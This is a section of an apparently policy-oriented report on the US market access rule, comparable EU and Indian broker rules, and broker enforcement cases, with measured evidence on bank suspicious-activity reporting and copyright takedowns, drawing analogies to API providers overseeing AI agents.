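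Suppose a small investment fund uses an algorithm to trade shares, and its broker has chosen these settings:

| Check | Setting for this client |
|---|---|
| Authorised users | Two traders and one registered program |
| Price | Within 5% of the last trade |
| Size | At most 20,000 shares per order |
| Duplicates | No second order for the same stock, quantity and price within one second |
| Legal requirements | No halted or restricted stocks; borrowing arranged for short sales |
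| Credit threshold | $5 million in buy orders per day |

The figures are illustrative. By noon the fund has sent $3.4 million in buy orders. Its program then sends a limit order to buy 2,000 shares at no more than $50 each. The last trade was at $49.90.

1. The broker's system recognises the program as an authorised user.
2. The price is about 0.2% above the last trade, the quantity is a tenth of the maximum, and there is no matching order in the previous second.
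3. The stock is neither halted nor restricted, and the short-selling check does not apply to a purchase.
4. The order is worth $100,000, which takes the day's total to $3.5 million, below the $5 million threshold.
5. The system sends the order to the exchange. When it trades, the broker's surveillance staff receive a report.

All of this normally happens in a tiny fraction of a second, with no one at the broker looking at the order.

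Next, the program misplaces a decimal point and sends an order for 2,000 shares of another $50 stock at a limit of $500. The order could cost up to $1 million, which is within the $1.5 million left under the credit threshold. But the limit is about ten times the last trade price, so the system rejects the order and does not count it towards the day's total. Without the price check, the fund could have paid up to $500 a share.

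In the afternoon, a fault in the program makes it send 40 orders in two seconds, each for $50,000 of a different stock. This problem is harder to catch because every order has a reasonable price and size, and none duplicates another. The first 30 orders use up the remaining $1.5 million and bring the total to exactly $5 million, so the system blocks the last ten.

The credit threshold limited the damage, but the fund still has up to $1.5 million in shares it did not mean to buy. A limit on orders over a short period would have worked better. If the broker had suspended the program whenever it sent more than $500,000 of orders within one second, only ten of the 40 would have got through. The rule mentions limits over a short period, but the broker has to decide how tight to make them. A very tight limit would interrupt the fund on days when it had a good reason to trade quickly.

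The burst could have been worse if the fund traded on three exchanges and the broker ran a separate $5 million check at each. The fund could then have bought $15 million of shares without breaching any limit. SEC staff require brokers to coordinate such systems. One acceptable method is to divide the threshold into smaller limits that add up to it, such as $2 million at two exchanges and $1 million at the third, but the fund might then be blocked at one exchange while still under its limit at another. According to FINRA, some brokers still rely on separate systems without looking at a client's total activity.

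Suppose the fund fixes its program and asks for a higher limit that afternoon. The broker may raise the limit, perhaps to $6 million, if it thinks this is appropriate and records its reasons. It should also make sure that the limit returns to $5 million afterwards. Many brokers also use "soft" blocks, which hold a suspicious order until an employee releases or rejects it. A mistaken block may therefore delay the order by a few minutes, although the client can lose money in that time if prices are moving.

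### Pending changes to the US rule

In June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, which restricts trading at a worse price than another venue displays (*The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS*, 2026). The proposal would also amend the market access rule, which refers to Rule 611 in an exemption for brokers that route orders between venues on an exchange's behalf. *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes these as conforming amendments, which would leave the market access rule's checks unchanged. The comment period ended on 17 August. In October, *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that changes to Regulation NMS, the set of rules that includes Rule 611, could come in early 2027.

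### Checks on clients in the European Union

The EU's equivalent is Article 17(5) of MiFID II, its main directive on financial markets, with technical details in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589. Both have applied since January 2018. They prohibit firms from giving clients "direct electronic access" (which includes sponsored access) to a trading venue without controls. Unlike the US rule, they also apply to futures.

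Before giving a client access, a firm must investigate the client's ownership, trading strategies, internal controls, past trading behaviour, expected order volume and ability to meet its financial obligations, among other things. The firm must reassess its clients' systems and controls every year. A US broker also has to learn about a client to set a sensible credit threshold, but the market access rule contains no comparable list. If a client in the EU wants to pass its access on to its own customers, the firm must make sure the client investigates them to at least an equivalent standard.

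The pre-trade controls resemble the American ones, with limits on price, order value and volume. They also limit the number of messages and include a "throttle" on repeated automatic trades. After an algorithm has applied the same strategy a set number of times, the throttle disables it until a designated employee turns it back on. A throttle might have stopped the fund's burst well before the credit threshold did. The firm must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

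EU firms also need a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, including clients' orders, at every venue. The US rule does not mention one. A kill switch supplements pre-trade controls but cannot replace them, because it has no effect on orders that have already traded. In the fund's case, it could not have reversed any of the 30 orders that had found sellers.

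The firm is responsible for ensuring that its clients comply with the directive and the venue's rules. It must have a written agreement with each client that keeps the firm responsible under the directive. Clients may run their own checks, but the firm must apply separate checks whose limits only it may set or change.

### India's rules for algorithms that use a broker's API

India's framework is newer and covers retail investors. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued it in February 2025 as *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. Institutions could already send orders through a direct market access facility, while retail investors had begun to connect their own or purchased algorithms to brokers' APIs.

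A company that supplies trading algorithms through a broker's API acts as the broker's agent, as the law firm Finsec Law Advisors explains in *SEBI Issues Guidelines on Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. Suppliers must register with the exchanges, and brokers may deal only with registered suppliers. Brokers are also responsible for handling investors' complaints about algorithmic trading and for monitoring their APIs for prohibited activity.

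Several rules in the framework link an order to whoever sent it. Brokers cannot offer APIs that are open to anyone. Each client or supplier needs its own access key and must connect from a fixed IP address that the broker has approved. Algorithmic orders carry an identifier from the exchange, which can use a kill switch to stop all orders with a particular identifier.

The exchanges also approve the algorithms, which goes further than the US and EU rules. If users can see and reproduce an algorithm's logic, the requirements are fairly light. If the logic is hidden, the supplier must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm. An investor who writes a personal algorithm has to register it, through the broker, only if it exceeds a speed threshold, which the National Stock Exchange set at ten orders per second. Someone whose program buys a few shares each morning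 can therefore avoid most of the paperwork. The threshold is easy to measure, but a slow algorithm can still place one very large mistaken order, which brokers' ordinary limits on order size have to catch.

SEBI planned to start the framework on 1 August 2025 but moved the date to 1 October after brokers and algorithm suppliers asked for more time. On 30 September, SEBI (2025) extended the timetable again and introduced the requirements in stages. The full framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

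### Why brokers can carry out the duty

Clients cannot easily avoid the checks, since anyone who wants to trade on a US exchange has to go through a broker with access to it, and all such brokers have the same duty. A client that one broker refuses can try another, which may set different limits but must run the same kinds of checks. However, some trading may move out of the rule's reach, and if much of it did, the checks would cover less of the market. In September 2026, for example, the SEC allowed certain crypto projects to support trading in tokenised stocks (digital tokens that represent shares) for five years without registering as exchanges or dealers, according to Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*.

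Most of the required checks compare numbers, which software can do at machine speed with little judgement. The broker's system can block the $500 order using only the last price and a percentage limit, regardless of why the fund wants the stock or whether buying it is wise. Duplicate orders and restricted stocks are similarly easy to detect. Manipulation depends on intent, so brokers mostly look for it afterwards, using patterns across many orders.

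Brokers are also easy to hold to account. Regulators license them, examine them regularly, require them to keep records, and can revoke their right to do business. FINRA and the exchanges operate a consolidated audit trail, a database of every order, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options, so an investigator can reconstruct what a broker let through without relying as heavily on the broker's own account.

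Even a clear, measurable duty on licensed firms can need regular inspection. In December 2025, fifteen years after the SEC adopted the market access rule, FINRA was still finding some brokers with unreasonable limits and others that could not show why they had chosen theirs.

### Reasonable controls, not insurance

FINRA describes a broker as "legally responsible for all trading activity" under its MPID. The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage risk, and a broker cannot excuse a missing check by saying that the client placed the order. But the broker is not strictly liable for everything a client does, because a harmful order can get through without the broker having broken the rule.

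Suppose the fund sells the shares from its 30 unwanted orders at a 2% loss, or $30,000. The market access rule does not make the broker reimburse the fund. If the fund cannot pay for the shares, the broker may have to cover the trades, but that obligation comes from its role in settling them. A regulator applying the rule would ask whether a $5 million threshold was reasonable for this client, whether the broker should have had a tighter limit on bursts of orders, and whether the checks worked as intended. If the answers were satisfactory, the broker would have complied despite the loss.

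A broker with no check for duplicate orders breaks the rule even if no client ever sends a duplicate. In this respect the rule imposes Huang's act-based liability, though the standard for designing each check is closer to negligence. Hamdani's objection to strict liability is therefore a weak argument against the rule.

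## What enforcement cases show about the market access rule

The market access rule covers a broker's own orders as well as its clients'. When the broker's own software or staff make the mistake, an enforcement case shows only how well the broker controls itself. A case shows how well the broker acts as a gatekeeper when a client sends the orders and the broker lets them through. An API provider resembles a broker with clients, while a company that runs its own agent is closer to a broker trading for itself.

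### Knight Capital's faulty update

In 2012, the broker Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August, its software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the errors began with an update to Knight's order router, a program that split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight meant the update to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

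1. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop by itself.
2. The new code reused a yes/no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
3. In late July 2012, a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
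4. On 1 August, customers' orders with the setting switched on reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. It sent out small orders continuously, no matter how many had already traded.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

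Knight could have caught the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the technology team tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

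The SEC penalised Knight for its missing controls, not for the bug. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing linked that limit to the software that sent orders. Staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight added an average of about $2 million of unwanted positions every second that morning, so an automatic stop at the limit would have prevented almost all of the loss.

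Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it could have added little to the firm's incentive to avoid such errors. After Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, that incentive was not enough to make it review its controls as a whole, and it fixed only that particular fault.

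### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London broker made a similar mistake on 2 May 2022, under UK rules on algorithmic trading. A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. This created an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK markets, traces what happened to the order:

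| Stage | Effect on the $444 billion order |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order entry system | Stopped $248 billion |
| First checks in the execution system | Blocked seven more orders, leaving $189 billion |
| Checks during execution | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Trades before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion sold |

The order entry system had shown the trader a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large financial firms, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were soft, and the trader overrode them all at once. A second pop-up showed that the remaining orders totaled about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

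The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. By then an index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close, and Citigroup later lost $48 million. One team that should have been monitoring the trading was on leave, and its replacement did not react to 284 alerts. Another monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts, and the team emailed about the problem about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

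A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had not. London had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock within a basket, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

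Enforcement cases seldom show what working checks stopped, but this one does. Automatic blocks and suspensions stopped about $418 billion, or 94% of the mistaken order, while the warnings that the trader could override stopped none of it. An operator who has to approve an agent's actions one by one could easily let a mistake through in the same way. For example, a mechanic who has approved 200 harmless orders for brake pads may not read the next request carefully.

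### Morgan Stanley and the limits it raised

David Miller worked at Rochdale Securities, a broker that sent its customers' orders to market through Morgan Stanley's electronic trading desk. On 25 October 2012, a customer purportedly asked Miller to buy 1,625 Apple shares, worth about $1 million. Miller bought 1,625,000 shares for almost $1 billion. Apple was about to announce its earnings, and Miller planned to share the profit with the customer if the price rose, or to claim he had made a typing error if it fell.

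Rochdale had a daily limit of $200 million at Morgan Stanley. The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2014) explains that this was a standard starting limit for new clients, not one chosen for Rochdale. When an account representative saw that Miller's orders would exceed the limit, she asked Miller whether they were a mistake. Miller said no, and she asked a supervisor for a higher limit. The desk raised it to $500 million at about 12:39 p.m. and to $750 million at about 3:23 p.m. Miller had not asked for either increase and did not know the orders were close to a limit.

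Each increase needed two supervisors, one to enter it and another to confirm it. Both times, they recorded the reason as "trading style", an option in a drop-down menu. One of the confirming supervisors wrongly believed that the limits were mainly there to catch typing errors. Miller's orders also set off 20 soft alerts, nearly all for individual orders above $10 million, and staff released every order within seconds. Morgan Stanley could not produce any record of the desk ever refusing to raise a client's daily limit for an order that exceeded it.

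Morgan Stanley's desk bought about 860,200 of the shares for Rochdale, at a cost of roughly $525 million. Apple's price then fell. Rochdale lost $5.3 million, which left it without enough capital to trade, and it closed within months. Miller went to prison for 30 months. Morgan Stanley paid a $4 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

In announcing the penalty, the SEC (2014) called brokers that give clients direct access "important gatekeepers". It penalised Morgan Stanley because the firm's written procedures gave staff no criteria for deciding whether to raise a limit, not because the firm failed to recognise a fraud, which would have been difficult from the orders alone. The automatic check worked, and would have stopped Miller at $200 million if employees had not raised the limit.

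Keeping the original limit would have blocked about $325 million of the purchases. It might also have prompted someone to call Rochdale's management, who could have compared Miller's order with the customer's. But about 47% of the shares did not go through Morgan Stanley, so Miller evidently had another route to the market and might have used it for the blocked purchases too. He could substitute one route for another within a single afternoon, even though the rule required every broker with market access to have similar checks.

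### Wedbush and its clients' unknown traders

The broker Wedbush Securities was one of the five largest firms by trading volume on Nasdaq. It had about 50 sponsored access clients, which together traded an average of 10 billion shares a month. Some of these clients passed their access on to hundreds or thousands of individual traders, many of them abroad. The SEC (2014) found that Wedbush violated the market access rule from July 2011, when most of the rule took effect, until at least January 2013.

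About 80% of the clients used their own trading software or leased it from another company. The risk settings were inside that software, and clients could change them or switch them off. Wedbush had no contract with the software companies, although it had collected emails from many of them stating that only Wedbush controlled the settings. In April 2011 one of its largest clients used a type of order that Wedbush had not authorised. Wedbush told the software company to close the route for such orders but did nothing to stop anyone from reopening it, and the client was using the route again by November.

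When a client opened an account, Wedbush ran background checks on the client's principals but not on its traders. It sometimes checked traders' names against US sanctions lists, but only after the client had given the traders access. It usually left the client to keep the list of traders. If a client disabled a suspicious trader, Wedbush could not stop that person from returning under a new ID. An API provider would face a similar problem with a customer that serves thousands of its own users through one account.

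Wedbush also received many warnings. Exchanges reported suspected wash trades, in which a trader buys from himself to fake activity. When a report showed the same trader on both sides, Wedbush asked the client to look into it, and sometimes accepted a bare denial or got no reply. In February 2011 a Wedbush executive told one client that some of its trading looked like layering, which uses large numbers of sham orders to move a price. The exchanges were still reporting the same pattern in that account in September 2012. Late in 2011 Wedbush's managers discussed the risks of a client with thousands of nearly anonymous foreign traders. They decided to keep that client but accept no more like it, and did not drop it until October 2012.

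Financial incentives probably contributed to the delay. The sponsored access business belonged to the most profitable division of Wedbush's parent company. The two executives mainly responsible for its controls received bonuses of $310,000 and $105,000, which depended partly on the division's profits and therefore on how much clients traded.

The annual review required by the rule exposed none of this. On a Friday, a compliance officer asked two internal auditors for a review, and they reported the following Monday that controls were adequate. Their report did not mention the market access rule, sponsored access or any specific control. Wedbush's president then certified that the firm complied. In November 2014 Wedbush admitted breaking the law, paid a penalty of about $2.4 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant.

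### Who bore the losses

The four cases differ in who paid for the failure.

| Case | Whose orders | Loss | Who bore it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | The broker's own software | More than $460 million | Knight | $12 million |
| Citigroup | The broker's own trader | $48 million | Citigroup | £61.6 million |
| Morgan Stanley | A client's trader | $5.3 million | The client | $4 million |
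| Wedbush | Clients' traders | Not quantified | Other investors, if manipulation succeeded | About $2.4 million |

Even without a regulator, Knight and Citigroup had strong financial reasons to prevent their own errors, while Morgan Stanley and Wedbush had weaker reasons to prevent misconduct by their clients. A broker risks a loss if a client cannot pay for its trades, but manipulation by a client that can pay costs the broker nothing and brings in commissions. This supports Kraakman's view that gatekeepers may have too little reason of their own to act. The penalties in the two client cases were too small to add much incentive.

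### Ten years of fines and the cost of compliance

Brokers paid about $80 million in fines over the rule's first ten years, according to an article in Law360 (2021). In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the SEC estimated that the rule applies to 500 brokers and that each spends 160 hours a year on it. At the SEC's hourly rate, their combined time comes to about $35.8 million a year, and hardware and software add about $10.3 million.

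That is roughly $92,000 per broker per year, or $92 per client for a broker with 1,000 clients. If the number of brokers was about the same in the first decade, fines averaged $16,000 per broker per year, less than a fifth of the cost of compliance. A broker that cared only about fines might be tempted to skip the work, but one that ignored the rule completely would face a much higher risk of a fine than average and could lose its licence. The SEC prepared the estimate for a review of paperwork burdens, and it does not include trades that clients lost because a check delayed or wrongly blocked an order. Costs also vary widely between firms, and a broker with thousands of sponsored traders to identify would need far more than 160 hours.

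### Faults that examiners keep finding

FINRA's examinations cover many brokers that never appear in a published case. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists some faults that closely resemble those at Morgan Stanley and Wedbush. Some brokers raise credit limits during the day without approval or a recorded reason, or forget to lower them afterwards. Others do not review completed trades for manipulation. Some set limits on order size or price without considering how many shares the market can absorb, so a limit may be too high to stop a damaging order.

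A limit that is too high is hard for an examiner to spot, because the broker can show that the limit exists and that the software enforces it. Citigroup's $2 billion limit per stock meets both conditions. Examiners therefore have to ask why the broker chose that number.

FINRA also reports that better brokers give staff written steps to follow before releasing an order held by a soft block, require them to record why they released it, and have a supervisor review those decisions separately. Morgan Stanley had required a reason and a second approval for raising a limit, but the reason was picked from a menu in a few seconds, so the second supervisor had nothing to check. FINRA does not say how many brokers had each fault, so its findings cannot show whether compliance has improved since 2011.

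### Whether the rule prevents harm

Enforcement cases are a poor basis for estimating how well the rule works, because regulators bring a case when a control has failed, and nobody publishes the mistaken orders that brokers' systems block. The rule covers about 500 brokers, so the three US cases could mean that the checks nearly always work, or that most failures do little visible damage and go unnoticed. SEC staff identified weaknesses at Wedbush through an examination that no market disruption had prompted, which suggests that some serious failures are found only through inspection.

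The cases also provide almost no evidence about false positives, because regulators do not penalise brokers for blocking too much. Morgan Stanley's employees may have released alerts so quickly because earlier alerts had nearly all been harmless, but the SEC's order gives no figures on this. In controlled tests, including those with AI trading agents, researchers can count both the bad orders and the good orders that a check blocks.

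The rule's effect is hard to measure by comparing brokers, because it applied to all US brokers with market access and left no similar group exempt. Comparing the years before and after the rule is also difficult, because exchanges introduced their own curbs on sudden price moves in the same period.

*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* measures one effect of the rule by examining November 2011, when brokers had to begin checking clients' orders against credit and capital thresholds before sending them to market. The checks slowed orders, and some strategies that depended on speed left the market. Trading then became cheaper for other investors.

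Dealers who post prices lose money when a faster trader acts on an old price before they can update it. Suppose a dealer offers shares at $50.00 and news arrives that makes them worth $50.05. A trader with unfiltered access might buy at $50.00 before the dealer can change the price, costing the dealer five cents a share. Dealers charge everyone slightly more to cover such losses. When the checks slowed the fastest traders, dealers had more time to update their prices, and competition led them to pass the entire saving on to the investors who traded with them.

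This is good evidence that mandatory checks need not make a market worse for its ordinary users, which was a reasonable fear in 2010. However, the benefit came from the delay the checks caused, not from any errors they prevented. It would not carry over to most AI agents, since slowing down an agent that buys brake pads, for example, does not make them cheaper for other buyers.

### Setting the standard through enforcement

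The Law360 article calls the rule's first decade a textbook example of regulation by enforcement. The SEC required controls that were "reasonably designed" but issued little formal guidance on what that meant. Brokers had to work it out from penalties and from informal guidance, most of it from FINRA and the exchanges. The article criticizes the unclear standards and "moving targets". Wedbush made a similar complaint when the SEC charged it in June 2014. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Charges Wedbush Securities With Violating Market Access Rule* (2014) quotes the firm's objection that it was unfair for the SEC not to have given advance notice of its expectations.

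Wedbush was a poor example of the problem, because the rule's text required "direct and exclusive control" over the checks and Wedbush's clients could switch them off. In May 2011, the SEC's staff had also sent the firm a letter about its weak controls, and that July they met its executives to discuss the largest client's unidentified traders. One of those executives had written to the SEC about the proposed rule on the firm's behalf.

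The criticism is fairer in Morgan Stanley's case. The rule required a limit, and Morgan Stanley had one. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that brokers should base limits on due diligence and keep them under review, but a broker could have read this without realising that its written procedures needed criteria for every increase. The case made that clear to other brokers two years after Miller's trades. Because Morgan Stanley settled, no court considered whether the SEC had read the rule correctly, and the SEC stated in the order that its findings bind nobody else.

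The argument for a flexible standard is that a single limit could not suit 500 different brokers. A $200 million daily limit might be too low for a large pension fund and far too high for the small investment fund in the earlier example. A fixed limit would also go out of date as markets changed. Even the Law360 article accepts that the SEC may have meant well in letting each firm tailor its controls.

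The SEC could have let each broker choose its own limits and still specified how to raise them. From the start, it could have required a written explanation for each increase and confirmation from someone at the client other than the person placing the orders. This would have suited large and small brokers alike, and Morgan Stanley's staff would have known what to do when Miller's orders reached $200 million.

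Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era*, writes that the SEC is recalibrating enforcement under its chairman, Paul Atkins, but warns brokers not to assume that regulators' priorities have changed. FINRA appears open to outside recommendations for updating its enforcement process, and lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* thought the changes could make the process more transparent.

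## Measured results from banks, online platforms and drug distributors

Enforcement cases against brokers show what happens when a check fails, but not how often checks succeed or whom they wrongly stop. The evidence is better for banks, websites that handle copyright complaints, app platforms and drug distributors. All have had duties to police their customers, and researchers or officials have measured at least some of the results.

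### Banks and suspicious activity reports

A US bank must verify who each customer is and learn enough about the customer's normal business to notice unusual activity. It must report suspicious activity and all cash transactions above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The law forbids the bank to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report. Only the customer check is gatekeeping in the narrow sense, which excludes reporting.

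Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service searched FinCEN's data in 94% of their cases. Only 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a report, although 88.6% had at least one on the main suspect. Reports therefore help with existing cases much more often than they lead to new ones.

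The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of the cash reports filed in FinCEN's portal from 2014 through 2023.

Estimates of the share of criminal money that authorities recover are all low, but they vary widely because nobody can count criminal income directly. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the effect on criminal finances below 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures, in which authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion a year while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, cites an estimate of less than 1% from Interpol and the UN's drugs and crime office. Compliance Week's *FATF focus on criminal asset recovery points to a more investigatory role*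 gives 1 to 2% of $4 trillion, which it attributes to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international standard-setter on money laundering.

Money recovered is an incomplete measure of bank checks, because the checks may also deter crime or make it more expensive. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) cites estimates that launderers charge their clients 5 to 15% of the amount laundered. If bank checks account for even a tenth of that fee, they cost criminals more than the seizures in Pol's estimate. Even so, *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), a review by a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, concludes that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed money laundering.

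One part of the US system recovers a much larger share. When a victim of online fraud reports a payment, FinCEN can ask its foreign counterparts to help freeze the money. Victims reported $362.6 million through this programme in fiscal 2025. FinCEN's partners froze half of it, and $95.5 million went back to victims. These cases are easier than most because somebody had already noticed the crime and knew where the money went, so the authorities did not have to search millions of reports for the payment.

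### When high fines make reports useless

Takáts uses the story of the boy who cried wolf to explain how a bank can report too much. In his model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and then receives a high or low signal of money laundering. It decides whether to report, but a report cannot convey how suspicious the transaction is. The government then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank only if it proves laundering in a transaction that the bank did not report, and it does not penalize the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

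A bank that sees a low signal will still report the transaction if:

**β × I × F > c**

Here β is the chance that a low-signal transaction is laundering, I is the chance that the government uncovers laundering without a report, F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing a report.

Suppose 1 in 100 transactions is laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 transactions, 1,080 give a high signal, and 90 of those are laundering. The other 8,920 include ten cases of laundering, so β is about 0.11%. If I is 5%, monitoring costs $5 and a report costs $50, the fine affects the bank as follows.

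| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 10,000 transactions | Share of reports that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $23,000 | Does not monitor | 0 | None filed |
| About $23,000 to $892,000 | Monitors and reports high signals | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Above about $892,000 | Monitors and reports everything | 10,000 | 1% |

The model's numbers are illustrative. With the highest fines, the government does no better than if it chose transactions to investigate at random, and it prosecutes no more laundering than if banks reported nothing.

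The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes harder, which makes the bank more likely to be caught, so the same fine becomes a stronger threat. Takáts suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, or charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would double the cost of a report, and the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything would rise to about $1.8 million.

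US data up to 2004 fit the theory. Fines rose steeply, and the annual increase in reports from banks more than doubled after 2001, but money-laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. Prosecutors may have had other priorities, particularly after the attacks of September 2001, so this is fairly weak evidence that excessive reporting caused the decline.

Italian data give a more direct test. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared inspected banks with similar uninspected banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspections raised the number of suspicious transaction reports by about 18%. Italy's financial intelligence unit rated the reports, and the share with high ratings did not fall. The increase came mainly from inspections that led to action by the authority, which could be as mild as a letter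 of reprimand.

About half of the additional reports still had low ratings, so the authority received more useless reports as well as more useful ones. The inspected banks also rated more of their own reports as high-risk, but the authority's ratings did not confirm this improvement. The authorities did not choose banks at random, so the result depends on whether the researchers adjusted for the relevant differences between banks.

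In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion about Italy. They studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy began asking banks to rely more on judgement and less on fixed criteria. They concluded that false alarms probably increased while missed cases decreased. They inferred the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, because nobody can observe all the laundering that banks miss. The two studies are compatible, since inspections may improve a system that still produces too many reports.

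Gara and colleagues also describe Unger and van Waarden's comparison of the Netherlands and the United States. Both countries moved to a similar system based on judgement. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors concentrated on educating banks, but only more numerous in the United States, where supervisors relied on harsh penalties.

US banks have long asked for more feedback on the reports they file. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that the Treasury and some law enforcement agencies measured how useful the reports were but did not consistently share the results. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually did not track how useful the reports were, so FinCEN had little to pass on. Without this feedback, banks have no good way to improve their reports.

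In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' programmes more on effectiveness and less on technical compliance. Morrison Foerster (2026) expects the proposal to focus supervisors on significant or systemic failures. The change could reduce defensive reporting, but only if banks also learn what investigators find useful.

### Customers whom banks drop

A bank can also avoid fines by refusing customers who might be risky. In a 2018 report, GAO estimated from a survey that 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico had closed accounts over money-laundering risk. The same share limited or refused accounts for types of customer considered high-risk, because those customers attracted closer oversight. The Charity & Security Network, an association of non-profits, found in 2017 that two-thirds of US charities working abroad had difficulties with banks, such as delayed transfers and closed accounts.

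Some of those closures were surely justified, though neither survey shows how many. But a bank that drops a whole category of customers is no longer distinguishing good ones from bad. A small charity that sends money to Somalia earns the bank little in fees and could cost it a large fine. An API provider could turn away security researchers for the same reason, since their harmless requests often resemble an attacker's.

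### Copyright complaints

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a US website that stores users' material can avoid liability for their copyright infringement if it removes material promptly after a valid complaint. This safe harbour does not require the website to search for infringement. If the user sends a counter-notice, the website must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Search engines have a similar safe harbour for links, but without the same restoration procedure.

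Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample of more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's web search. About 30% of the sampled requests were questionable. In 4.2%, the material at the link did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would be roughly 4.5 million requests in the full set. Others had problems such as not clearly identifying the material or ignoring a possible fair use defence.

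A questionable request is not necessarily wrong, and the researchers had no court decisions to compare the requests with. The data also provide little evidence on whether removals reduced piracy, but they show that automated complaints can produce an enormous number of errors even when most are valid. If an AI agent could file complaints against other agents, an API provider would need a way to identify careless complainants.

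The researchers also interviewed companies that receive complaints. Some of these companies removed material they thought was probably lawful because they feared liability. Users seldom sent counter-notices, and many did not understand the procedure or were afraid of a lawsuit. A sender is liable for a false complaint only if it knowingly misrepresents the facts, and a website that removes lawful material has little to fear from the user. The right to appeal therefore did little to offset the incentive to remove material.

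### Apple, Facebook and the FTC

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required technology companies to police the developers who build on their platforms. This is the closest precedent for an API provider, because these developers write their own software but depend on the platform's services. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Bendix and MacKay, 2022) compares how Apple and Facebook responded between 2010 and 2020.

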